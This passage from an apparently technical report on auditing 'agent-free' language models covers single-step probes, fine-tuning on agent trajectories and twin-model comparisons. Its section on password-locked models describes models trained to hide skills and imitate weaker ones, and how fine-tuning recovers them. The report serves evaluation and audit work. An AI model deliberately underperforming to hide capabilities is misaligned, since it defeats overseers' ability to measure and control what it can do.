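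In the most demanding probe, the program replays the recorded steps before the decisive one, and the model then has up to three steps to finish the task. Any change that passes the tests counts, however different it is from the recorded one. The score is pass@K, computed directly as the share of tasks that at least one of K attempts solves. At K = 32, scores ranged from 2.5% to 45.8% on DeepSWE and from 35.7% to 83.7% on SWE-bench Verified.

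Base models need help to act even at a single step. The context ends with a statement that the investigation is complete and an instruction to make exactly one edit to the existing code, followed by the opening characters of a tool call. Even with those characters supplied, only half of the replies in a small trial contained a readable action, and 27% edited the repository. The scores therefore still include many format failures. The added instruction also settles when to edit, which the model would have to decide for itself in a complete run.

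### How well the probes predict agent scores

Yu and colleagues ranked ten base models by each probe and compared the rankings with the scores of the models' post-trained versions. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The probes in the table use runs from DeepSWE, and the other tests are ordinary code benchmarks. RepoBench XFirst tests whether a model can predict the next line of code in a repository, CRUXEval-O whether it can predict the output of a short program, and MBPP and HumanEval whether it can write short functions.

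| Test of the base model | Correlation with SWE-bench Verified | Correlation with Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte on the decisive action | 0.964 | 0.833 |
| Pass@32 from the decisive step | 0.951 | 0.930 |
| Four-way choice | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| RepoBench XFirst | 0.830 | 0.505 |
| CRUXEval-O | 0.758 | 0.523 |
| MBPP | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| HumanEval | −0.394 | −0.571 |

With ten models, two rankings that differ only by three separate swaps between neighbours have a rank correlation of 0.964. HumanEval scores have a slight negative correlation with the models' later agent scores. MBPP scores range only from 67.2% to 86.0%, so the benchmark can hardly order models whose later agent scores span 42 points.

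Yu and colleagues report no confidence intervals. A standard approximation for ten models gives a range of about 0.80 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.964, and about 0.3 to 0.97 for the 0.830 of RepoBench XFirst. The data therefore support preferring any of the three probes to HumanEval, but not firmly ranking the probes or claiming that they all beat RepoBench. When the recorded runs come from SWE-bench Pro, the correlation for the four-way choice falls to 0.61, while that for bits per byte stays at 0.96.

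These correlations may also partly reflect the developers' skill at post-training. A company that builds a strong base model probably also does good post-training, so a test of the base model could predict the final score without measuring the model's agentic potential. To check this, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each of three base models on the same data for 1,000 steps, or 16.8 billion tokens.

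| Base model | SWE-bench Verified after identical fine-tuning | Bits per byte | Four-way choice | Pass@32 from the decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Base | 28.5% | 0.149 | 33.4% | 13.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-Base | 53.1% | 0.100 | 34.4% | 34.6% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 61.2% | 0.092 | 36.2% | 46.9% |

With runs from SWE-bench Pro, all three probes ranked the three models correctly. A random ranking would be correct one time in six. With runs from DeepSWE, only the takeover probe ranked them correctly, and each of the other two swapped two adjacent models. The check is encouraging because it removes the differences between developers' recipes, but three models are too few to show how strong the relation is.

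### APTBench and its faulty questions

APTBench came a year earlier and covers far more kinds of steps. Qin and colleagues turned agent tasks and successful runs into 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on deep research, in which an agent searches the web to answer a query or write a report. Some questions test planning, for instance by showing the model the run so far and asking for the best next step. Others ask it to write the next command, or test a narrower skill such as locating a bug or choosing the report statements that a web page supports.

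A language model often wrote the wrong options for the multiple-choice questions by introducing errors into the right one. In a plan to install software, it might change the order of the steps, leave one out or add a redundant one. For code fixes, the wrong options were patches that had failed to solve the issue.

On the software questions, average scores ranged from 22.7 for Llama3.2-3B to 52.6 for Kimi K2. Qwen3-4B scored 38.8, while SmolLM3-3B, a model of similar size, scored 24.3. Qin and colleagues think such gaps depend mainly on whether the pretraining data was optimized for agent tasks, but they compared finished models and didn't vary the data. If they are right, an agent-free model should get a low APTBench score, and that score may reflect the training data more than how hard the model would be to turn into an agent.

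The questions about the next command require an exact match, so a model gets no credit for a different search that would also have found `kernS`. GLM-4.5 scored 0.00 on one set of these questions, while its smaller relative GLM-4.5-Air scored 26.97. The zero looks like the result of a formatting fault, so single-step tests can produce false zeros too.

Yu and colleagues checked 1,682 of the software questions and judged 727 of them, or 43.2%, invalid because the official answer was wrong or another option was equally right. The share ranged from 27.2% for questions about choosing a fix to 90.5% for questions about handling installation errors. One question asks how a dataset was processed, and its official answer is to reinstall a software package. Another has two identical options, only one of which counts as correct. Both questions are plainly broken, but the exact percentage deserves some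 caution because Yu and colleagues relied on automated review, with code execution where needed, and were proposing a rival test.

Even so, APTBench's averages predicted agent scores well. On the same ten base models, Yu and colleagues found that scores on the software questions had a correlation of 0.879 with SWE-bench Verified, and scores on the deep research questions had a correlation of 0.903. Both are slightly higher than the 0.867 they found for their own four-way choice test using DeepSWE runs. Individual parts of the software test had much lower correlations, down to 0.232 for writing the next command in a bug fix.

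A test can evidently rank models well even when many of its answers are wrong. Faulty questions add noise that partly averages out over thousands of items, and the rest of the score may reflect broad abilities, such as following a long context, that help with any such question. The deep-research questions predicted coding scores at least as well as the coding questions did, which also suggests that broad abilities matter. Such a test is good enough for a developer choosing a base model, but not for an auditor. A model deliberately trained without agent environments may be strong in those broad abilities and still be a weak agent, and a test that mostly measures broad abilities would overrate it.

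*On Predicting the Post-Training Potential of Pre-Trained LLMs* (Li et al., 2026) proposes RuDE, a related method that depends on the same kind of comparison. RuDE tests whether a base model can tell better answers from worse ones, using a judge model to decide which answers satisfy a written rubric. The judge extends the approach to work that has no executable tests, but the results depend on its judgments. IQuest Research also uses bits per byte for IQuest-Q1, its command-line model.

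### Reading the scores in an audit

All these tests rank models, but none sets a threshold below which a model counts as a weak agent. An auditor can still compare the agent-free model with the ten base models by running the same probes on it, with the same recorded runs and settings. If its scores matched those of Nemotron-3-Nano-Base, the nearest precedent would be that model, which reached 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified after full post-training. This would give some indication of what the agent-free model could do after much more training, but it wouldn't measure how the model performs as shipped or how little training it would need.

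The precedent is also loose because developers intended all ten models to become agents, and some may have included agent runs in mid-training. In such models, knowledge of code and skill as an agent probably grow together, whereas agent-free training is meant to separate them. The evidence also covers only coding and command-line work, and even moving from one to the other made bits per byte and the four-way choice weaker predictors.

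An agent-free reasoning model has also been through post-training, unlike the models behind these correlations. Reinforcement learning on mathematics may have made its outputs less varied, as Yue and colleagues found, or changed its style so much that it assigns a low probability to an agent's terse edit. Its bits per byte could then get worse even if it can fix the bug as well as before. Running the probes on both the original base model and the finished model would show how much of a poor score came from post-training. To measure bits per byte, the auditor needs the weights or a service that returns probabilities for text the model didn't write, while the takeover probe needs only ordinary outputs.

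A more basic limit is that a better agent doesn't have to choose better actions at each step. Zhu and colleagues took intermediate states from runs by a 4-billion-parameter model before and after agent training, sampled 16 next actions from each version, and scored them. The trained version had the higher average score on only 46.8% of states in a multi-turn coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a grid-crossing puzzle, but it completed more tasks when it had enough turns. A single-step test on those states would have scored the two versions about equally, or scored the worse agent higher.

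The trained version's advantage appeared after mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action into the run, the trained version chose the better next action in 67.3% of the coding states and 65.7% of the FrozenLake states. Continuing from those states, it solved 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. Its advantage also grew later in a run.

The NVIDIA probes may miss much of this because they start from runs that a strong agent has already brought close to success and stop after at most three steps. An auditor could add tests that start from a mistake. In the SymPy run, the auditor might insert an edit to the wrong function and a test that still fails, then give the model 20 or 30 steps to notice the mistake, undo the edit and find the real fault. A model that does well at the decisive step but can't recover from the inserted edit probably knows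 enough about the code but lacks the skill that agent training adds.

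## Fine-tuning on agent trajectories as a test

A model that has the coding knowledge for a task but can't recover from a mistake may need a great deal of agent training to become useful, or very little. The most direct way for an auditor to find out is to fine-tune copies of the model on increasing numbers of agent trajectories, run every copy on the same benchmark, and plot the score against the amount of data. This tests the strongest claim the developer could make, that the model stays weak even after a small amount of further training.

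### Measuring the adaptation cost

The adaptation cost is the amount of agent training data a model needs to reach a stated agent score. If S(n) is the score after fine-tuning on n trajectories, then

cost(s) = min { n : S(n) ≥ s }

Suppose a model solves 2% of tasks before fine-tuning, 11% after training on 50 trajectories, 26% after 200 and 34% after 800. With this training setup, reaching 30% takes between 200 and 800 trajectories, and training one more copy on 400 would narrow the range. Better trajectories or a better recipe might reach 30% with fewer, so the measured number is only an upper limit on what the model needs. A developer who claims that the model needs at least a certain number can't prove it this way, but can show that a serious attempt to reach 30% with fewer failed.

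Each set of trajectories should contain all the smaller sets, so that a higher score at a larger size doesn't come from a lucky change of examples. One unrepresentative draw can then distort the scores at every size, so the auditor should repeat the series with the trajectories in a different order. Because trajectories differ greatly in length, the auditor should report the number of tokens as well as the number of trajectories. The report should also give the number of passes over the data, since extra passes take computing time but no new data. As with fitted scaffolds, the auditor has to choose the training settings on one set of tasks and report scores on another.

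### The Kimi-Dev experiment

In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran nearly this test on a 72-billion-parameter coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had trained it mainly on single-turn problems. In some, the model read a bug report and a list of the repository's files and named the files to change. In others, it read those files and wrote the edit. It also practised writing tests that reproduce a bug. Its reinforcement learning covered only the editing step, with a reward of 1 or 0 depending on the test results.

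When a fixed program chained these steps together, Kimi-Dev solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one fix and one test per task. With 40 of each, and a rule for choosing the fix that did best on the tests, it solved 60.4%. The program decided what happened next, so the model wasn't working as an agent.

To turn the model into an agent, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,016 public trajectories of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working in SWE-agent. It then solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt per task, about the same share as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024. Each fine-tuning run in the study took at most two hours.

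Yang and colleagues also compared four starting points, each a later stage of the same model:

- Qwen2.5-72B-Base, the plain base model
- the same model after mid-training on about 150 billion tokens of software data
- that model after fine-tuning on single-turn reasoning by DeepSeek R1
- the final Kimi-Dev, after reinforcement learning

They fine-tuned each model on nested sets of 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,016 trajectories. They also tested each one with no fine-tuning and after a single training update.

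The plain base model reached its best score with the full set, which holds 1.5 × 2²⁸ tokens, or about 403 million. Kimi-Dev matched that score with 100 trajectories, which hold 2²³ tokens, or about 8.4 million. The ratio is

(1.5 × 2²⁸) / 2²³ = 1.5 × 2⁵ = 48

The ratio depends on the target score. When a model's curve is flattening, gaining the last point or two takes a lot of extra data, and using the model's best score as the target counts all of that data. If the base model had come within a point of its best score after 2,000 trajectories, the ratio for that slightly lower target could be nearer 18. An auditor should therefore report the number of trajectories needed to reach each of several target scores.

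With the full set of trajectories, the gap between the two models was much smaller. Over three runs of the benchmark, or 1,500 attempts, the agent made from the plain base model succeeded 578 times (39%) and the one made from Kimi-Dev 718 times (48%). The trajectories made both models into usable agents, and Kimi-Dev's earlier training mostly reduced the number of trajectories needed.

Yang and colleagues examined where the extra successes came from. They had a language model mark the point in each run where the agent had finished its first fix but not yet tested it. At that point, the agent made from the base model had 484 correct fixes and the one made from Kimi-Dev had 605. This difference accounts for 121 of Kimi-Dev's 140 extra successes, and only 19 came from what the agent did afterwards. Kimi-Dev's agent did improve more after that point, with a net gain equal to 13% of the runs still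 failing, against 9% for the base model's agent. But the single-turn training mainly improved the first fix, which is the task it trained the model on.

Before any fine-tuning on agent trajectories, Kimi-Dev scored lower in SWE-agent than the version from just before its reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had overfitted it to the single-turn format. The disadvantage disappeared once fine-tuning on trajectories began. An auditor who tested both versions without this fine-tuning would have called the final model the weaker agent, even though it was at least as easy to train into a good agent.

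### The agent data in Kimi-Dev's mid-training

Kimi-Dev was exposed to agent behavior during mid-training. Its data included about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text, half of it reasoning about which files to change and half of it simulated agent interactions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generated the interactions using imitation tools that could open, search and edit files but not execute anything. Yang and colleagues then rewrote real commits as a series of thoughts and edits, and added moments in which the agent opens the wrong file and decides not to edit it.

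They repeated the synthetic text four times during training, so the simulated runs supplied about 40 billion of the 150 billion tokens. That is about a hundred times as many as the 5,016 trajectories contain. The simulated runs used different tools from SWE-agent and gave no practice with a shell, but they taught the model to act, read the result and act again.

This matters most for the 48-fold ratio, because the plain base model had none of this mid-training. Before fine-tuning and after a single update, the mid-trained model did worse than the two later versions, but it caught up once it had 200 trajectories. Most of the saving over the base model therefore came from the stage that contained the simulated runs. That stage also included 70 billion tokens of pull-request data, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Singhal and colleagues found that natural software data alone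 barely raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified after heavy fine-tuning, so the simulated runs may account for much of the saving.

The comparison among the three later versions is cleaner because all of them had the same mid-training. It shows that single-turn reasoning helps a model adapt when agent data is very scarce. It is still unknown whether it helps as much in a model that has never seen an agent run, real or simulated. Testing this would require repeating the mid-training without the simulated runs.

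### Revealing a skill or teaching it

When fine-tuning raises an agent score, it may have revealed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. The difference doesn't matter for a claim about how much fine-tuning the model needs to reach a given score. If the model reaches 30% after training on 100 trajectories, anyone with the weights and those trajectories can produce an agent that solves 30% of the tasks.

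Whether fine-tuning reveals a skill or teaches it matters for the claim that the model is weak under the best prompting. If a little fine-tuning reveals the skill, a prompt that nobody has tried yet may reveal it too, but prompting probably won't produce a skill that fine-tuning has to teach. The distinction also determines whether keeping agent data out of training did more than hide the skill.

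In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid a model's skill to test whether fine-tuning could reveal it. They trained the model to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For coding problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter one. They then fine-tuned the locked model on good answers without the password.

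On tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, where an answer is one letter, recovery took a few hundred examples. The effect also spread to other subjects: in a model with both coding and mathematics locked, examples from one brought back skill in the other.

The locked models are an extreme case, because each contains a complete, working version of the skill behind a simple switch. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that hidden skills may be harder to reach in real models. To check whether locking skills late in training made them too easy to unlock, they trained small models from scratch with some skills already locked. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount. An agent-free model may have only parts of a skill that it has never combined. A sudden jump in performance after fine-tuning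 on a handful of trajectories is therefore good evidence of latent skill, but a slower rise doesn't rule out latent skill.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) also hid skills behind a password and compared several ways of recovering them. Fine-tuning worked best. Few-shot prompting and writing the start of the model's reply worked moderately well, while directly altering the model's internal activations did not. An auditor who only uses prompting could therefore miss a skill that fine-tuning would reveal.

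### Agents from 78 examples

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case of agent training with very little data. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter open model, on 78 trajectories of software and research work. Its average score on AgencyBench, which has ten long tasks of the same two kinds, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. The trajectories were long, averaging 42,400 tokens, so the set totalled about 3.3 million. GPT-5 produced them while working with four doctoral students, who retried each task until it succeeded.

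GLM-4.5 was also already an agent. Its developer had built it for agentic work, and it had the highest score of the four untuned models in the main comparison. The study shows that a small amount of data can greatly improve an existing agent, but not that it can create one.

The gain was also fairly specific to the benchmark. The average on seven other tests of coding, science and customer service rose only from 42.1% to 45.6%. The trajectories came from the same command-line program used in the benchmark runs, so the model may have learned to use that program well and to recognise what such tasks require. A smaller related model, GLM-4.5-Air, also improved with the same data but reached only 34.3%, below the larger model's starting score.

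The comparison with other training sets is the most useful part for an auditor. Fine-tuning GLM-4.5 on 10,000 examples from an existing collection of coding runs raised its score only to 47.8%. The score fell to 36.7% with 7,610 web-agent examples and to 29.2% with 260 trajectories from another public set. An auditor who had used only the last set might have concluded that fine-tuning couldn't improve the model. The number of trajectories means little without a description of their contents, and an auditor should try at least one small, carefully chosen set alongside the large public ones.

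### Measuring how much a model learned

Another way to separate revealing from teaching is to limit how much the training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) did this by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of the gap.

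A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold at most 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. That seems too little to contain a new skill, so the rest of the model must have supplied most of it. The argument gets weaker as the number of parameters grows, since ten thousand hold 20 kilobytes, which is enough for a short manual.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure instead how much useful information a model takes from its training data:

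EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits the model needs to predict the i-th training example just before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the average number of bits it needs for an unseen example after training. A model that learns nothing that carries over to new examples has an EDL of about zero, as happens with random labels no matter how long it trains.

How EDL per example changes as the training set grows is more informative than the total. In the invented case below, two models start at 10 bits per example. One already has the skill and only has to learn that the task calls for it, while the other has to learn the skill itself.

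| Training examples | Has the skill: bits after training | EDL per example | Lacks the skill: bits after training | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.0 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.0 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 4 | 4.7 |

With two examples, the first model's EDL is 10 + 4 − 2 × 3 = 8 bits, or 4 per example. Its per-example figure falls because most of the improvement came from the first example. The second model's figure rises because each new example makes the earlier ones more useful. Donoway and colleagues expect the figure to fall when fine-tuning reveals a skill the model already has and to rise when it teaches a new one. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to trained models, reports that when a model already has the skill, a few bits from a single example can unlock much of its best performance.

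A model learns the format of an answer quickly, so EDL per example may fall at first even when the model still has to learn the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself. For trajectories, that means leaving out the fixed parts of each tool call, as Yu and colleagues did when they measured bits per byte.

In another experiment, Donoway and colleagues first taught a model multiplication in one notation. This cut the information needed for a later multiplication task by a factor of 10 to 100, so that training on the later task looked like revealing an existing skill rather than teaching a new one. Single-turn training in finding bugs and writing edits may do something similar for agent tasks. The agent skill would then already be partly present, and fine-tuning would not fit clearly into either category.

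The measure is not yet ready for use in an audit. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, and the supporting experiments used models of up to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. The measure also tracks how well a model predicts text, and a model can get better at predicting recorded runs without getting better at completing tasks itself.

### Testing whether filtering worked

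Research on dangerous knowledge shows one way to test whether filtering training data kept a model from learning something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier protections added after pretraining. The filtering did not visibly harm the models' other abilities.

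Comparing the filtered model with an unfiltered one makes this a good test. A developer of an agent-free model could make the same comparison by training two small models that differ only in whether their data includes agent trajectories, then fine-tuning both on the same nested sets. If the filtered model needs several times as much data to reach each target score, the filter removed something that is hard to restore. If the two models score the same after a few dozen trajectories, the filter removed little more than knowledge of the format. Results from small models can't show whether the same is true of a much larger model, whose stronger component skills may make up for the missing trajectories.

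Agentic skill is probably harder to filter out than knowledge of biology. A model can't easily work out specialised facts it has never read, but it can build much of an agent's skill from coding and reasoning. The plain Qwen base model in the Kimi-Dev study reached about 39% on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on 403 million tokens of trajectories, which isn't much more data than the biology models had withstood. The cases aren't directly comparable, because Kimi-Dev's makers hadn't built the Qwen model and nobody had deliberately filtered agent runs out of its data.

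*Deep Ignorance* also found that models whose training data had been filtered to remove dangerous knowledge could still use that knowledge when a prompt or search tool supplied it. A few worked examples in the context might similarly help an agent-free model perform agent tasks, so few-shot tests are still needed even if the model needs a lot of fine-tuning.

### Controls that separate the two

An auditor can fine-tune a weaker model on the same trajectories, such as a smaller one from the same family that also had no agent training. If both models improve by about the same amount, they probably learned most of the skill from the trajectories. If only the stronger model improves, it must have started with something the weaker one lacked. That could be a latent skill or a general ability to learn quickly, so this control isn't decisive alone. SWE-agent-LM, a 32-billion-parameter model trained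 on the same data as Kimi-Dev, reached 40.2%, which suggests that the trajectories account for a good part of Kimi-Dev's 48.6%.

Fine-tuning on scrambled trajectories can test how much of the gain comes only from learning the format. The auditor keeps every command valid but swaps in actions from other tasks, so that an action no longer follows from the output before it. This adapts the random-label check to agent runs. If a model improves as much from scrambled trajectories as from intact ones, it mainly needed to learn what a command looks like.

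Another control is to fine-tune a model in one domain and test it in another, for example by training it on customer-service runs and testing it on bug fixing. In the locked models, skill revealed by fine-tuning carried over widely, while newly taught skill should stay closer to its training examples. The result still needs careful interpretation, because a newly taught general lesson, such as checking a result before submitting, can also carry over. Yang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned agents on newer bugs and on nine programming languages other than Python. After fine-tuning on few trajectories, the models with single-turn reasoning training had a clear lead over the plain base model, but the lead narrowed as the number of trajectories grew.

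Finally, the auditor can limit the size of the weight change. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI-safety group Redwood Research, notes that fine-tuning for a particular skill can optimise any part of a model, or even just a learned prompt. The auditor could train a few thousand parameters, then more, and see how many it takes to raise the agent score. The weaker model should get the same restricted training, because some gains may come from easy habits that even a tiny change can instil.

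Suppose fine-tuning on 50 coding trajectories raises an agent-free model's score from 2% to 28%. The same trajectories raise a smaller model in its family only from 1% to 5%, and scrambled versions raise the agent-free model only to 7%. Training just 5,000 of its parameters on the real trajectories raises its score to 22%, and its score on web research rises from 4% to 15%. These results suggest that the model already had the skill. If the scrambled trajectories had raised its score to 25%, the model would mainly have lacked the format, and the auditor should go back to the scaffold and try to supply the format there. If training the 5,000 parameters had left its score at 4% and web research hadn't improved, the trajectories would probably have taught most of the skill.

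### Why the test can understate skill

Poorly chosen training data can hide skill as well as fail to reveal it. Training on agent runs alone may weaken abilities the agent needs, such as following precise instructions. An auditor should mix in some general data and check that scores on ordinary coding and reasoning questions don't fall.

More data can also make a model temporarily worse. In the Kimi-Dev study, the version with reasoning training but no reinforcement learning performed much worse when fine-tuned on 200 trajectories. Yang and colleagues think it may have memorised a narrow pattern in that set. An auditor who stopped there would have overestimated how much fine-tuning the model needed, so a bad result at one dataset size shouldn't end the series of tests.

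The choice of teacher also affects how much ability fine-tuning recovers. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers from a weak 7-billion-parameter model, the students did better than that teacher but stayed below their own hidden level, no matter how many answers they saw. They also fell short when the examples were good but hard for them to imitate. A reasoning model may have this problem with ordinary agent runs, because training on their short thoughts could make it lose the long reasoning it does well. A possible remedy is to have the model write its own reasoning before each recorded action and then train it on the result.

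A developer could also deliberately make a model hard to fine-tune. The auditor would then be measuring resistance to particular training methods rather than a lack of skill, so they would need to try methods the developer hadn't prepared for.

### What reinforcement learning would add

Unlike fine-tuning on trajectories, reinforcement learning doesn't need good examples, but under the coverage principle it needs the model to succeed occasionally. In the password-locked models, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden skill in coding and explaining bugs. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model, because that model solved so few problems that training had few successes to reinforce.

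An agent-free model that fails nearly every run is in the same position. It makes sense to fine-tune it on a small set of trajectories until it completes some tasks, then continue with reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues found that combining the two often worked in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone, even when the examples were mediocre.

Before running reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned model, an auditor can estimate whether it is likely to help by counting the training tasks that the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. In Kimi-Dev's single-turn reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues set aside problems that the model failed in all 16 attempts and brought some back once the model had improved.

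Kimi-Dev's developers didn't use reinforcement learning on complete agent runs, so the model could score higher than 48.6% as an agent. The fine-tuned model solved 74.0% of tasks when given ten attempts at each. If reinforcement learning mainly makes occasional successes reliable, as Yue and colleagues argue, it might close much of that 25-point gap. The evidence on agents is mixed, and few training runs would close the whole gap, but a developer who reports only the score after fine-tuning hasn't accounted for a known way to raise it.

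Reinforcement learning on agent runs is also harder. It needs many tasks that a computer can execute and check, and Yang and colleagues cite work in which training often became unstable once runs exceeded a few dozen steps. Someone who can fine-tune a model in a weekend on a public set of trajectories may not manage reinforcement learning. An auditor should therefore report the trajectories and tokens used for fine-tuning separately from the tasks, attempts and computing time used for reinforcement learning.

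## Comparison with agent-trained baselines

Suppose an agent-free model solves at best 28% of SWE-bench Verified after prompting, scaffolding and a little fine-tuning. Whether that makes it a weak agent depends on which model it is compared with. Qin and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on agent runs through three stages of pretraining, and it scored 30.65% with ASAP, their scaffold for base models. The agent-free model looks ordinary next to that one, but weak next to MiMo-V2.5, which scored 74.00% after post-training.

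An agent-trained baseline also shows whether leaving out agent data made any difference. A small model may score 10% because it is small. If a version with agent training scores 12%, leaving out the data had almost no effect, and a larger model trained in the same way may turn out to be a good agent. If the version with agent training scores 50%, the missing data explains most of the weakness. But an agent-free model that solves 28% of tasks is just as useful to a malicious user whatever the agent-trained version scores.

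### Choosing a baseline

The best baseline is a second model that the developer trains from the same starting point, with the same settings and number of tokens, but with agent data replacing some of the other data. Any difference in score too large to be chance then comes from that replacement. Training the second model is expensive, and usually only the developer can do it, so it may exist only at a small scale.

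Comparing one model before and after agent training is cheaper, and an auditor who has the weights can do it. However, the extra training may change several things at once, since the model also sees more tokens, and perhaps longer texts and more instructions. The auditor can correct for much of this by giving another copy of the original model the same amount of extra training without agent data, then comparing the two trained copies. If the "after" model is a company's finished product, the difference reflects all of its post-training, not just the agent training.

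Comparison with an unrelated model of similar reasoning skill is the least effective way to isolate the effect of agent training, because the models also differ in size, data and the skill of their developers. The six models with nearly equal MMLU scores had agent scores spanning 30 points, so models matched on reasoning can still differ widely as agents. A developer can also make its own model look weak by choosing the strongest available agent for comparison. If an auditor has only unrelated models, it is better to use several and report the range.

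Whichever baseline is used, the auditor needs to put the same effort into eliciting both models' abilities. If the auditor spends 80 hours fitting a scaffold to the agent-free model and runs the baseline in a standard one, the gap in agent ability will look too small. If both models run in a tool format that only the baseline was trained on, the gap will look too large.

### One model across five training stages

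Qin and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout their model's pretraining and began adding agent runs in stage 3, so the model can be compared before and after that change. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, adapted with ASAP.

| Checkpoint | Agent runs in training | Context length in training | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of stage 2 | No | 8,000 tokens | 10.15% |
| Two-thirds through stage 3 | Yes | 32,000 tokens | 22.95% |
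| End of stage 3 | Yes | 32,000 tokens | 27.30% |
| End of stage 4 | Yes | 128,000 tokens | 29.95% |
| End of stage 5 | Yes | 256,000 tokens | 30.65% |

Formatting failures are not the main reason for the 10.15% solve rate. From the end of stage 1 to the end of stage 2, the share of turns the scaffold could parse rose from 88.81% to 99.41%, and the share of tool calls that were valid rose from 79.78% to 97.06%. The model could therefore operate the scaffold by the end of stage 2, but only 36.33% of its runs produced a patch that applied to the code, and fewer than a third of those patches solved the task.

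After stage 3, more runs produced a patch that applied (63.88%). The model also ran tests in 65.64% of runs and got stuck repeating commands less often. About 43% of the applicable patches solved the task, up from about 28% after stage 2. The score was therefore 27.30%, whereas the increase in applicable patches alone would have brought it to only about 18%.

During the last third of stage 3, Qin and colleagues' general-benchmark average, which covers knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code, rose by only 0.09 points, while the agent score rose by 4.35. During the last third of stage 2, the general average rose by 2.31 points and the agent score by only 0.73. An auditor who matched an unrelated baseline to the agent-free model on general benchmarks could therefore pair two models with very different agentic skill.

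### Separating agent data from context length

Stage 3 introduced agent runs and also quadrupled the length of text the model trained on, and either change could have raised the score. Agent runs are long, and ASAP allows a single tool output of up to 100,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 tokens. To handle such lengths, the stage 2 checkpoint relied on YaRN, which stretches a model's context beyond the length it trained on, so it may have lost track of a file it had printed for reasons unrelated to practice as an agent.

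The rise within stage 3 doesn't settle the question, because the model kept training on both agent runs and longer texts. An auditor with the transcripts could compare the two checkpoints on runs that stayed under 8,000 tokens, though short runs are probably also easier. A better test would repeat stage 3 at the longer length without the agent runs.

NVIDIA's experiment comes close to that test. Singhal and colleagues mid-trained two versions of their model, one with agent runs and one without, both at a context length of 256,000 tokens. After identical fine-tuning, the version with agent runs led by 3 points on SWE-bench Verified, a difference that context length can't explain. The lead is far smaller than the 17 points that Qin and colleagues' model gained in stage 3, but after mid-training, both NVIDIA versions had trained on a large set of agent data, which gave the version without agent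 runs a chance to catch up.

### Twins with and without agent data

Singhal and colleagues measured the 3-point difference in OpenHands, their default scaffold. They also ran the fine-tuned models in five other scaffolds. The "no mid-training" column gives results for the original model, which received only the fine-tuning.

| Scaffold | No mid-training | Mid-training without agent runs | Mid-training with agent runs |
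|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7% | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| OpenCode | 52.0% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Codex | 42.1% | 45.9% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 50.7% | 60.9% |
| Pi | 45.7% | 48.8% | 59.9% |
| Hermes | 43.3% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Mean | 48.1% | 49.9% | 59.8% |

Including agent runs in mid-training raised scores by about 10 points on average across the six scaffolds, and by 15 in Codex. An auditor who had tested only in OpenHands would have concluded that they made little difference. Singhal and colleagues made each comparison only once and warn that differences of one or two points may be due to chance, but most of these gaps are much larger.

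Some of the advantage probably comes from familiarity with the tools. The agent runs included some from Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code, so the version trained on them had already seen those formats. Singhal and colleagues note that their results can't separate the effect of varied scaffolds from the effect of adding agent runs at all. A scaffold that neither twin has seen would be a fairer test of general skill.

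The gap between twins also depends on how much training they receive afterwards. *daVinci-Dev* mid-trained two versions of a 72-billion-parameter model, one on pull requests alone and the other on the same pull requests plus recorded agent runs. After identical fine-tuning on about 18,500 successful runs, the version with agent runs scored 57.8% on SWE-bench Verified and the other scored 56.5%. The 32-billion-parameter versions scored 53.6% with agent runs and 52.9% without them.

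Before fine-tuning, only the twin trained on agent runs could work as an agent, so leaving them out did make a difference. However, someone with the weights and enough trajectories could then remove nearly all of that difference by fine-tuning. The fine-tuning runs were also in the mid-training data of the twin trained on agent runs, so the other twin was partly receiving the same examples later. A twin study should therefore report the gap before and after fine-tuning, and the number of trajectories it took to close it.

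### Agentic pretraining for web research

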